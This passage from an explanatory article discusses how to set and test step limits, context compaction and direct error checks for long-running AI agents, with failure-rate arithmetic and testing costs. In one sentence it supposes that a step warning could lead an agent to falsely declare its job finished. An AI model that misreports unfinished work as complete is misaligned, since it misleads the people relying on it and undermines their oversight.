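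Some of those answers may have been complete, so this doesn't prove that Opus 5.5 gave up too soon. Another possible reason it scored below the ordinary harness at small budgets is that it rarely compacted its context, and the harness removed the oldest messages when a request became too long.

Devoto and colleagues also use the term "context anxiety" for compacting earlier than necessary. They had told the models to consider compacting only when the budget was 85% full. Without that instruction, Kimi K3 typically first compacted at 29% of a 128,000-token budget instead of 84%, and Opus 5.5 at 16%. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro also scored about 8 points lower without the instruction than they did with the ordinary harness, at budgets of 128,000 tokens or more. GPT-6.1 Sol and Opus 5.5 showed no comparable change in accuracy.

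A warning such as "eight steps left" could encourage an agent to declare the job finished. It would be safer to tell the agent to finish the current batch, save its work and leave the rest to another session. The company can compare the quality of the last few steps with and without the warning. If the warning makes the work worse, the harness can count steps without telling the agent and begin closing the session between batches.

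### Checking for errors directly

A good argument for relying less on counters is that a program can check for problems directly. It can confirm that the rules are still in the context, that the tests pass and that both databases contain the same customers. Such a check may catch an error at step 3, well before a 50-step limit would stop the agent. Clock time is an especially poor substitute for these checks because it passes even while the agent is only waiting.

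Direct checks can also justify longer sessions. Suppose that, in the worked example, an independent check finds four in five failures in time to repair them. At 200 steps, the upper bound would fall from 9.5% to about 1.9%, just within the company's tolerance, so sessions could be four times as long as the step limit alone would allow.

But the company would have to know that the check catches four in five, including in long sessions. Some errors are hard for any program to recognize, such as a gradual change in how the agent interprets an ambiguous request. A step limit still helps with these errors and in untested situations. If the longest test was 200 steps, the company has no direct evidence about step 400, even if every automatic check still passes.

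### Keeping the limit up to date

Any fixed limit can soon be wrong. Anthropic's resets were essential with Sonnet 4.5 but had become "dead weight" by Opus 4.5, so the company removed them and let the agent run as one continuous session with compaction. Cognition has also changed its practice and, according to Anthropic's customer story *Working at the frontier*, lets Claude Fable 5 work through the night. The story is promotional and gives no failure rate, but it shows how quickly a limit from 2025 could become unnecessarily strict.

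A new model can also be worse at something that matters, as Claude Opus 4.7 was on the long-context needle test. Richard and colleagues recommend specifying when evidence expires and making someone responsible for the remaining uncertainty. For the database agent, evidence might expire when the model or compaction prompt changes, or when a memory entry changes what the agent may do without asking.

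After a change, the company can repeat the 300 runs at 50 steps. If the upper bound stays below 2%, it can keep the limit and then test longer sessions. If not, it needs a shorter limit or more checks. It should also change one part of the harness at a time. When Anthropic's engineers removed many parts at once, performance fell and they couldn't easily tell which ones had mattered.

The cost of testing depends mainly on session length. If each of the 900 runs in the example cost $1.83, like Avilla's brief, the test would cost about $1,650. For an agent that works for 20 hours at a time, even 300 runs would take 6,000 hours of agent time, although many could run at once. A company that could afford only 30 runs could not rule out a failure rate of nearly 10%, even if every run succeeded. Testing shorter stretches of work and putting a check between them would then be cheaper.
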